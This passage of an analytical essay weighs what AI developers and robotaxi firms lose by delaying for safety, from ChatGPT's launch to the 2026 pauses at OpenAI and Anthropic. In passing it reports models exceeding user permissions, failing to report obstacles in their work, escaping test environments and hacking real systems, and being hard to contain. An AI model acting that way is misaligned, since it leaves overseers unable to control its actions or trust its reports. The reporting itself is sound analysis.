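Across 490 scenarios with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, both copies recommended the cooperative action 47% of the time on average, and the 15 models ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. In the 317 stag hunts, the average was 57% and the range was 20% to 85%. Both categories mix release decisions like NovaMind's with other dilemmas, such as whether to limit autonomous weapons, so the rates are only weak evidence about delaying a release in particular.

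Some models cooperated less often in stag hunts than in prisoner's dilemmas, although cooperation should be easier in a stag hunt. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 31% of the stag hunts and 59% of the prisoner's dilemmas, and Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 70% and 98%. These models were evidently responding to something besides the incentives, perhaps how the story presented the danger.

Wording also affected the models' choices. In prisoner's dilemmas and in games of chicken (where both sides suffer most if neither gives way), adding numerical payoffs to the story reduced the share of socially best outcomes by an average of 10.6 percentage points. When the researchers gave only the payoffs, without the story, the models made the self-interested choice in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas.

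The benchmark also tests ways of helping the two sides cooperate, by describing them in the instructions. Across all the games and six models, adding a trusted mediator who recommended an action to each side raised the rate of socially best outcomes by 31 percentage points, while adding binding contracts raised it by only 3. In games of chicken, contracts raised the rate of crashes from 6% to 38%, because models that learned the other side would give way often pressed ahead. These results suggest that not every agreement helps, though a contract described in instructions is much easier to ignore than a real one.

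A model's answers are useful evidence of the advice a manager might get from it. They can also help researchers find confusing instructions before they pay people to take part. But they are poor evidence of what a company would do. The scenario states what each outcome is worth, whereas a company has to guess, and its managers have to answer to customers and investors. Claude Opus 4.5's 98% and Grok's 2% therefore don't show whether Anthropic or xAI would wait for a rival.

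### Telling firms about their competitors

Cullen, Faia and colleagues ran an experiment with real firms for *The Innovation Race* (2025) by adding questions to a Bank of Italy survey. About 3,000 Italian firms estimated what share of firms in their sector and size class were using AI or robotics. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half the correct figure, based on the previous year's survey. All the firms then said what they expected competitors to do by 2027 and what they planned to do themselves.

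Firms underestimated their competitors' adoption by an average of 24.6 percentage points. This average covers only the half of firms that weren't told the correct figure, because many of those that were told could go back and change their first answer. Part of the gap may exist only because the correct figure also counted firms that had planned to adopt by the end of 2024. But 93% of firms guessed too low, many by a wide margin, so most of the gap is probably real.

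The correct figure raised firms' average estimate of the share of competitors that would be using these technologies in 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4%. The table shows how it changed the share of firms planning to use each technology themselves.

| Technology | Without the correct figure | Change in percentage points | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 37.6% | +6.7 | 0.029 |
| Predictive AI | 48.1% | +2.1 | 0.515 |
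| Generative AI | 52.2% | −0.2 | 0.955 |

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark* reports "almost no measurable effect" on AI plans. That fairly describes the estimates, but they are imprecise. The 90% confidence intervals run from about −3 to 7.4 percentage points for predictive AI and from about −5.5 to 5.1 for generative AI, so the true effect on predictive AI could be as large as the estimate for robotics. The robotics estimate is also uncertain, since its p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 13 points.

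The contrast is sharper among firms that had underestimated their competitors the most. Their plans to adopt robotics rose by 11.2 percentage points, while their plans to adopt AI rose by only 0.2 points for predictive AI and 1.8 points for generative AI. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the effect on AI plans was clearly weaker, though it may not have been zero.

They suggest two reasons. First, about half the firms already planned to use AI, which left less room for an increase, although the researchers doubt that this explains the whole difference. Second, robotics is an established technology that many firms use extensively, while most firms using AI are still experimenting, so a competitor's robots are a clearer sign that a firm is falling behind. The design may also have contributed, because firms got one combined figure for AI and robotics, which manufacturers could easily have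 read as mostly about robots.

Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in a later experiment, *Innovation without Borders*, by giving firms figures specifically about AI investment. They surveyed 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries. Firms that got the correct figures planned to devote 10.13% of their investment over the next year to AI, compared with 8.33% for the others (p < 0.001). This makes it hard to argue from the Italian result that firms ignore their competitors' use of AI.

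Firms responded mainly to competitors in their own country. When they raised their estimate of the share of domestic firms investing in AI by one percentage point, they raised the planned AI share of their own investment by 0.57 points. Changes in their estimates for German, French and Italian firms had no significant effect. The leading AI developers may also respond to foreign competitors, because they compete for many of the same customers around the world.

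Firms may follow their competitors because they fear losing business, or because the competitors' decisions suggest that the technology works. The Italian experiment couldn't separate these motives. If fear of competition were the main one, the effect on robotics should have been stronger in markets with many competitors, but it was slightly weaker there, though not significantly. In the European experiment, the response to domestic firms was stronger in less concentrated markets, which suggests that competition does matter for AI. Learning from competitors' decisions resembles free riding on a rival's release, except that here what firms learn encourages them to go ahead.

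### Stakes, plans and safety

The online race is the only one of these experiments in which people could gain an advantage by taking a risk. The researchers controlled the rules, so they could give every pair the same competition and record every response. But the prize was £2, and the players were strangers with no staff or reputation to lose. People may take risks more readily when they have so little at stake. It's also possible that a company that could lose billions in revenue would feel far more pressure than the players did. The players couldn't talk to each other, so the experiment can't show whether competitors would keep an agreement to wait.

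The surveys reached managers of real firms, but their answers were only plans. UCLA Anderson Review notes that the researchers didn't check whether firms in the Italian experiment carried them out. The surveys also didn't cover safety. A firm that buys more robots after learning about its competitors has decided to move faster, but it may be just as careful as before.

None of these experiments measures how much business a firm loses by waiting. The rules of the online race set the loss, and the surveys didn't track firms' sales. Researchers could get closer to the question by telling a random half of surveyed firms that competitors had postponed an AI system for safety reasons, then comparing how many firms in each half postponed their own.

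## Two finished cases, chatbots and driverless taxis

The surveys didn't track firms' sales, but two markets are now old enough to show what happened to firms that held back. In 2022, Google and Anthropic were each withholding a chatbot from the general public when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In driverless taxis, Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, added cars and cities more slowly than General Motors' Cruise. Cruise lost its California permits after an accident in October 2023 and never reopened its driverless service.

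### Why Google and Anthropic waited

Google presented its conversational model LaMDA in May 2021. In August 2022 it let some people try a restricted version, but it offered nothing like ChatGPT, the open-ended chatbot that OpenAI launched on November 30. Within two weeks, employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Chief executive Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They worried that the system would give wrong answers that sounded right. Newsio (2022) reports that Dean contrasted Google with a small startup, which has less reputation to lose.

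These are mostly doubts about the product. Google may also have had a motive that its executives didn't mention. It earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly could have drawn people away from those ads. The executives also gave their reasons after ChatGPT had become a hit, when they had a decision to defend.

Anthropic's reasons had more to do with safety. It was a startup of about 50 people when it finished training the first Claude. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, reports that Amodei worried about the consequences of releasing the model and chose to continue internal testing. Amodei said in a podcast interview, reported by NDTV, that Anthropic feared setting off an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, from March 2023, explains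 that the company first used Claude for safety research and began offering it to customers once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

So Anthropic was more worried about how rivals would react to Claude than about what Claude might do. More testing can't remove that kind of risk, and waiting helps only if rivals would also have waited, at least for a while.

OpenAI apparently reacted anyway. Its managers had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, according to four people interviewed for an Inside Retail article. In mid-November 2022, rumors of Anthropic's project reached chief executive Sam Altman, who told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One of the four remembered having two weeks to do it. Roose (2023) had already described the same two-week order in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*.

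If these insiders are right, Claude brought ChatGPT's release forward by about four months, although Claude itself was not on sale. This is consistent with Amodei's view that the world "probably" gained a few months, because he is comparing what happened with a release of Claude in the summer. The race may have started later than it would have if Anthropic had released Claude, but earlier than if Anthropic had never built it. In the theoretical models where internal capabilities are hidden, a rival can't respond to a system until its owner deploys it, whereas on the insiders' account a rival responded to a rumor.

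### What they lost and what they won back

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users after a year, 300 million after two and 800 million by October 2025, according to a table in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. By autumn 2026 it had 1.2 billion.

Google hurried to respond. In February 2023 it announced its chatbot, Bard, with promotional material that included a false claim about a space telescope, and Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day. Mollman (2023) describes the "demoralizing" demonstration and a staff meeting in March at which employees questioned Pichai about the company's plans. Google's caution had also led to the loss of staff. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had helped create LaMDA, left in 2021 after Google declined to release their chatbot, and founded a competitor, Character.AI. Google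 brought them back in August 2024 through a licensing deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

The share price is a poor measure of how much the delay hurt Google, because investors were reacting to a botched launch as well as a late one. Google might have avoided the mistake with three more months of preparation. A firm that waits and then rushes can be hurt by both the delay and the mistakes it makes in rushing.

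By late 2025 Google had recovered most of its ground. Pichai (2025) told investors in October that the Gemini app, Bard's successor, had 650 million monthly users. In November Google released its Gemini 3 model, which Pichai later called a major milestone in *Q4 earnings call*. In early December, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and postponed other projects, including advertising, so that staff could focus on improving ChatGPT. Google's managers had reportedly used the same phrase about ChatGPT three years earlier.

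OpenAI's alarm was more about the quality of its product than a loss of users. ChatGPT's audience kept growing, to more than 900 million a week by February 2026. Google caught up in technology but did not clearly close the gap in users. Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026) reports that the Gemini app reached a billion users in October 2026. OpenAI counts weekly users and Google has counted monthly ones, and a product's weekly users can't outnumber its monthly ones. ChatGPT's lead over Gemini was therefore at least 23% in October 2025 and, if Google was still counting by the month, at least 20% a year later.

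Anthropic's position is more lopsided. The table compares the three companies in autumn 2026. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are from Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), and those for cloud revenue are from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

| Company | Users or customers | Quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|
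| OpenAI | 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying | $10 billion |
| Google | 1 billion users of the Gemini app | $30.7 billion (cloud business only) |
| Anthropic | About 40 million customers | $17 billion |

Google's figure includes ordinary computing and storage, and the chips it rents to other AI developers, including Anthropic, so it doesn't measure Gemini's sales. But cloud revenue had doubled in a year, and growth had sped up from 82% in the previous quarter, according to Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Search revenue also grew by 12%, so chatbots had not yet ruined the business Google had most reason to protect.

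Anthropic lost the consumer market and has not regained it. Amodei calls the decision "very commercially expensive" and thinks Anthropic probably lost the consumer lead because of it. In 2024, Perrigo estimated that it had cost Anthropic billions of dollars. The market Anthropic gave up can be sized very roughly: if all 100 million paying ChatGPT users paid $20 a month, the price of the Plus plan, they would spend $6 billion a quarter. Some pay more and some less, and Anthropic would hardly have won them all.

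Anthropic took about 16 months to recover in capability. Perrigo writes that Claude 3, released in March 2024, was by some measures the best model available to the public. Anthropic also overtook OpenAI, which had beaten it to market, in business sales. Fortune observes that Claude lacks ChatGPT's brand recognition, but that matters less to a company choosing a coding tool than to someone downloading a first chatbot. Losing the consumer market may even have helped Anthropic by pushing it towards customers who pay more, though nobody can tell whether it would have pursued them anyway if its chatbot had been a hit.

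### How much of that was the head start

Releasing a chatbot early helped only if people wanted to keep using it. ChatGPT wasn't the first chatbot open to the public, although OpenAI is usually said to have won consumers by going first. Meta put BlenderBot 3 online for Americans in August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT, and few people remember it. In November, two weeks before ChatGPT, Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific text, and took the demonstration down after three days of complaints that it confidently produced nonsense.

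Customer lock-in alone also doesn't explain ChatGPT's growth. By November 2023, when ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users, Bard and Claude were both open to the public. At least eleven in twelve of ChatGPT's present weekly users were not using it weekly then, so most of them formed the habit when they could have chosen a rival. The lasting benefits of OpenAI's head start were probably a name that had become nearly synonymous with AI and the money that investors offered because of it.

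The safety decision also explains only part of Anthropic's lateness. By Amodei's account, the reason for waiting disappeared once ChatGPT was out. Anthropic began selling Claude to businesses in March 2023 but didn't open a website for consumers until July, more than seven months after ChatGPT. A small company short of computing power might have been slow to serve millions of people anyway. If so, caution caused only part of the consumer loss that Amodei attributes to it.

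No chatbot accident changed the firms' competitive order. Wrong answers embarrassed Google and Meta, but they didn't injure anyone in public view, and chatbots needed no license that an authority could revoke. The first mover therefore benefited from going early without suffering the kind of accident included in the models, but that doesn't prove the risk was small beforehand.

OpenAI later delayed an open model, with little measurable loss. It had planned to release the model in early summer 2025. Altman postponed it in June because the researchers had found something they wanted to add, and again on July 11 for more safety tests, since OpenAI couldn't take the model back once people had downloaded it. Moonshot released Kimi K2 the same day, and two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and Z.ai, also released strong open models by the end of the month. OpenAI released its model on August 5,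 after retraining a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking and concluding that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. Chinese developers already led in open models before July, so their lead afterwards doesn't show that the 25-day delay hurt OpenAI. OpenAI also makes its money from closed models, so it had less to lose by delaying this model than by delaying the next ChatGPT.

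### Cruise's accident

Driverless taxis are a better test of what happens when the faster firm's product does serious harm. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. Waymo had run a driverless service around Phoenix since 2020, but California didn't let it charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023. That gave Cruise a 14-month head start in the city that mattered most to both. By that autumn Cruise had roughly 400 driverless cars, was also carrying passengers in Phoenix, Austin and Houston, and was preparing to open in several more cities. General Motors hoped for $1 billion in revenue from Cruise in 2025.

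On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Officials complained that Cruise hadn't shown them the dragging. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the whole video for regulators, over a poor internet connection in some meetings, but hadn't pointed out what happened after the car first stopped. The lawyers blamed bad leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators and paid a $500,000 fine.

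The company halted driverless operations nationwide within days of the suspension. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it cut about a quarter of its staff in December. Some cars returned to the roads in 2024 with people behind the wheel. That December, after spending more than $10 billion, General Motors stopped funding the taxi service. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

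This wiped out Cruise's head start in San Francisco. Passengers can install another taxi app in a minute, and Waymo's cars were already in the city. In the race model of Han and colleagues, a careful firm gains much more if it can take over the market of a rival that has had a disaster, and Waymo was able to do so. California punished Cruise but left Waymo's permits in place. If the state had suspended all driverless cars after the accident, Waymo would have gained nothing from its better record.

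The accident decided the result more than any first-mover advantage did, though the company's handling of it may have mattered as much as the injury. A more candid company might have lost its permits for a few months and then resumed service. The owners' patience also mattered. General Motors gave up about a year after the suspension, while Alphabet promised Waymo another $5 billion in July 2024.

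### Waymo's lead and Tesla's pursuit

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 by early 2026, and it now operates in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Herger (2026) notes in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that Waymo doesn't publish exact fleet sizes. The best recent trip figures come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the state had 1.53 million driverless rides in September 2026, up by half from a year earlier.

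Tesla is the late mover. It opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and has since removed the employees from a growing number of cars. When Texas's register of automated vehicles became public in late May 2026, Tesla had 42 vehicles on it. By November 10 it had 1,302, five more than Waymo, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* counts 1,556 two weeks later and reports that Tesla's service operates in eight cities.

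Registered cars aren't necessarily carrying anyone. By late November Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, its two-seat model without a steering wheel, but riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Distance driven gives a very different ranking, with Waymo far ahead. Tesla passed one million miles without a human supervisor in early September, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab hits the road as Robotaxi fleet reaches 'one million miles'* puts Waymo's lead at 200 million miles. Last summer Waymo was driving a million miles about every three days in California alone, though nearly half of those miles were without a passenger.

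Cruise is out of the driverless taxi market, but Waymo and Tesla are still competing for it. Tesla may yet take much of the market by expanding quickly from a late start, which complicates any argument that caution won. *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American road safety regulator was evaluating the Cybercab within a day of its first passenger rides.

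### The outcomes nobody can observe

No one can know how much Anthropic lost by not releasing Claude in 2022. The company might have grown as OpenAI did, but it might also have run out of computing power in a week or failed as BlenderBot did. Roose reports that ChatGPT's popularity shocked even people inside OpenAI, who were best placed to predict it. Amodei's estimate of the loss is an informed guess. It also flatters his company, because a bigger sacrifice makes Anthropic look more principled.

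The firms also differed in ways unrelated to timing. Google could withstand a delay because it had its own chips, thousands of researchers, and a search engine and phones through which to offer Gemini to billions of people. Its recovery is therefore weak evidence of how a startup would fare after the same delay. Anthropic's recovery is better evidence because the company began with far less, but it had unusually strong researchers and later raised billions from investors, including Google.

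A startup that held back a chatbot in 2022 and then ran out of money would probably have left no public record of the decision, so the known examples of cautious developers are mostly ones that recovered. The record for driverless cars is less skewed because the companies were large enough for their failures to make news. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020, a sequence similar to Cruise's. Argo AI had no comparable accident but still closed in 2022, because Ford and Volkswagen, which funded it, no longer wanted to wait for a return.

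Comparing one firm's results in two markets avoids some of this problem. Anthropic made a single decision in 2022 and had the same money and talent in both of its markets, yet it fell behind for years with consumers and pulled ahead with businesses. A difference in resources between Anthropic and OpenAI can't explain that contrast. Early habits and a famous name probably matter more with consumers than with businesses, though Anthropic's choice to concentrate on businesses must explain some of the contrast.

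Waymo provided another such comparison in 2026, when it stopped using freeways for more than two months. Its California rides fell from a peak of about 330,000 a week in April to an average of 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September, after freeway service resumed. Hubbard thinks the pause might explain the dip, but can't rule out other causes. At face value, Waymo lost about 13% of its rides for a summer by partly withdrawing, and lost none afterwards. Most of the missing passengers probably took human-driven cars instead, so no driverless rival had the chance to keep them.

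A harder test began on November 11, when California barred Waymo from freeways after its cars again drove into a construction zone, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). One of those places is Austin, where passengers can call a driverless Tesla instead.

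## The delays of autumn 2026 and what they cost

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed deployments in the autumn of 2026, though no authority had ordered them to, as California had ordered Waymo off its freeways. The delays followed a summer in which models from several developers escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked real systems, as Johnson (2026) recounts in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

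### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI's pauses began in August. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) reports that by August 21, OpenAI had put its largest run of reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for doing them well) on hold while it studied what Altman called "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, which added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It needs that extra computing power for as long as the monitoring continues, not only during a pause.

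Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in late September and, without giving a date, said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

On Monday, September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons in a statement included in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model didn't stay well enough within what users had authorized, and it didn't report well enough on the work it had done. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness". A model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle gets more done but is also more likely to exceed its permissions. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so OpenAI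 was probably holding back something customers would have paid for.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of November, so customers waited about seven weeks at most and could use the older GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI first paused in August, its former board member Helen Toner argued that pacing means giving a lab "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety bar rather than imposing a fixed delay. By that standard, the length of the delay matters less than whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the safety bar that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed.

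The evidence on that is mixed. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that the new model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two other tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked its work, which closely resembles Jain's second complaint. OpenAI says that extra instructions in its coding agent substantially reduce the problem. Because OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra and not with the withheld model, these results don't show how much the extra weeks helped.

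### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic had also paused some of its training by the beginning of September. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet security criteria before it could resume its previous work.

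On November 30, Amodei announced a larger set of measures. The table lists them with OpenAI's earlier ones.

| What the company delayed | For how long | Reason given | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training of its most advanced models | Until it had more safeguards | Existing safeguards were insufficient | Sales of existing models |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Up to about seven weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra came out | Overstepped permissions, reported poorly on its work | Sales of existing models |
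| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better protection against theft, better alignment | Smaller-scale research |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | Classifiers were below the standard needed | Sales of existing models |
| Anthropic: full internal use of one frontier model | During further testing | Monitoring and controls needed strengthening | Limited internal use |
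| Anthropic: use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training | Time for people to study the model | Safety and security research |

Misuse classifiers are programs that detect dangerous requests, and alignment here means getting a model to behave as its developer intends. Amodei's essay describes a six-week delay to pretraining, which Johnson's headline presents as a delay to a model's release. The pause in general release has no stated length, so it could last longer than the pretraining delay.

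Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. In a note to the essay, he added that the continuing research would make up for some, but not all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Anthropic is also moving staff to safety and security work. Mathur reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and that more than 100 others are following, including some senior technical leaders. This may slow the company more than the six weeks will, because the transfers have no announced end. But security work can also prevent expensive problems later. Anthropic says it has repaired more than 18,000 security weaknesses in its internal systems.

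### Who was ahead by December

OpenAI lost little ground on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. It was out of first place for about a week. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 169, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, which scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. On November 17, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's new model had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

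Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored. It might have put the company well ahead for six weeks, and the rankings would not show that lost lead.

Google kept releasing models throughout. Gemini 4 Neon, which came out on November 18, was its fourth Gemini 4 model since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). An earlier one, Gemini 4 Carbon, had taken first place on Artificial Analysis' index on October 28, when only selected users could try it. Neon ranked third, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). So Google's rapid releases did not leave it ahead of two competitors that had paused some of their work. But Artificial Analysis found that Neon did about as well as Anthropic's models at coding for roughly half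 the cost per task, which may matter more than rank to a customer with a large bill.

Models that tie on an index don't necessarily do equally well in the market. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi finds GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways, and still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. This is one person's preference, though a well-informed one.

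Public rankings also leave out the strongest models. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed their company could release the models safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted training to stop, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

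If that happened, a developer could appear to have fallen behind while its own researchers used the best model in the world. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Short-term spending on OpenRouter, the marketplace that Fradkin studied, is weak evidence of whether customers moved to a rival. It covers only requests that pass through OpenRouter, so it misses companies that buy directly from a developer or through a cloud provider. One large app could change the shares for a day by switching models or running a big job. Because demand for a new model takes weeks to settle, a single day's figures soon after a launch would also mix curiosity with lasting demand. Anthropic's November measures took no existing model off the market, so even perfect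 data from that week couldn't show what the measures will cost.

Revenue figures cannot yet show what the delays cost, because the third quarter, the latest for which both companies' figures are known, ended two days after OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. On December 4, a report that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets pushed down nearly all AI shares, according to the German investor page *Anthropic Aktie*. The missed targets could be partly due to the delays, but they could as easily reflect Anthropic's success with businesses, which began long before.

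### Why the shares rose

Heath wrote in August that it was hard not to imagine a strong market reaction if OpenAI had been a public company when it paused training. Anthropic was public by November, and its shares rose sharply in response to its announcement. They closed at $106.45 on Monday, November 30, up 15.9% from $91.88 on Friday, WPXI reports. The rise added roughly $200 billion to the company's value.

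| Share or index | Change on November 30 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | +15.9% |
| Palo Alto Networks (cybersecurity) | +10.1% |
| Alphabet | +7.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | +1.5% |
| Nvidia | +1.4% |
| S&P 500 | +0.7% |
| Microsoft | −1.2% |

The general rise in the market explains very little of this, since Anthropic's stock outperformed the Nasdaq by more than 14 percentage points. Comparing Anthropic with its rivals is harder because OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, and Microsoft, one of OpenAI's large investors, has many other businesses.

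Alphabet's rise has at least three possible explanations. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) connects it with a note from the investment bank Jefferies that placed Gemini Neon among the best models. Investors may also have expected Google to gain from Anthropic's delay. Finally, Alphabet is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, so it may have risen partly because Anthropic did.

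Investors had several other reasons to buy Anthropic's shares that day. The shares were recovering from a selloff in AI stocks that had taken them below their initial price of $83 the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*. They had risen about 11% on Friday and were up another 3% before trading opened on Monday, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at Monday's close, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy. An analyst at GF Securities had estimated that Anthropic's annualized revenue could approach $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*.

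The essay contained good news for investors, because Amodei wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own. Shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day as attention turned to that remark, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). So even if the essay did raise Anthropic's price, the cause may have been what it showed about Claude's abilities, and the delay may have slightly reduced the gain.

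Investors may also have known about the delay for a month. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's prospectus of October 26 disclosed that the company had "recently" decided to postpone pretraining a new model by more than a month. If this was the same delay, investors had taken it into account before the shares first traded, and on November 30 they could react only to the new details.

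Economists usually measure the effect of news on a share by comparing that day's movement with how the share normally behaves. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six earlier days and had ranged from $73.85 to $115.10, so a modest loss would be impossible to detect. If the delay eventually cost Anthropic six full weeks of revenue, for example, the loss would be about $9 billion at the October rate, less than 1% of the company's value on the Friday before the announcement. The share price would clearly fall only if investors expected the delay to damage Anthropic's position for years, and they evidently didn't.

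Anthropic's shares kept rising, reaching $126 on December 4. By then they were responding to new analyst ratings, news about encryption and the company's upcoming entry into another index, the Nasdaq-100, so the later gains are even weaker evidence about the delay.

### How much six weeks is worth

Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right arithmetically, since if Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival that kept working, six weeks would halve its lead. The best score on Epoch's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so six weeks amounts to about 1.6 points. That is only a third of the margin by which Fable 5.2 beat the old record, but it would be enough to separate two tied companies, as Anthropic and OpenAI roughly were in November.

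The arithmetic may understate the loss because AI progress is speeding up. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Tech Trenches notes that the estimate's range is 1.3 to 3 times. At double the speed, a developer that delays for six weeks misses as much progress as it would have missed in twelve weeks a year earlier.

But Anthropic has not paused all its work for six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) describes a model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts the pace of AI development. In that model, postponing the pretraining run while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, presumably because researchers keep finding better methods that the later run can use. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

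This doesn't quite contradict Amodei. The model estimates when certain capabilities will arrive, while customers care about when they can buy the next Claude and how good it is. Six weeks is probably a substantial delay to Anthropic's launch schedule, but it probably matters much less to its technical lead and could leave its research only days behind. The later product might also be a little better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November, which would win back some of the loss.

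The 14-day wait got less attention, but according to the same model it matters more. If Anthropic kept it up while AI increasingly automated AI development, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are medians from very wide ranges. They also assume the wait becomes permanent, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments.

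The 14-day wait sets Anthropic back only a little at first because it can still use the previous model. By the company's count, Claude leads 26% of its AI research work, up from under 1% in February. An older Claude does that work during the wait, so Anthropic loses only what the new model would have added. The loss would grow as Claude took over more of the research, and a competitor that didn't wait would gain a little with each new model. Google may be such a competitor. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself, according to Freedom Bunker.

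An earlier delay at Anthropic was much longer. Tech Trenches cites a post in which Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Anthropic's revenue still rose by almost half in the following quarter. It might have risen more without the delay, but the four-month wait clearly did not ruin the company.

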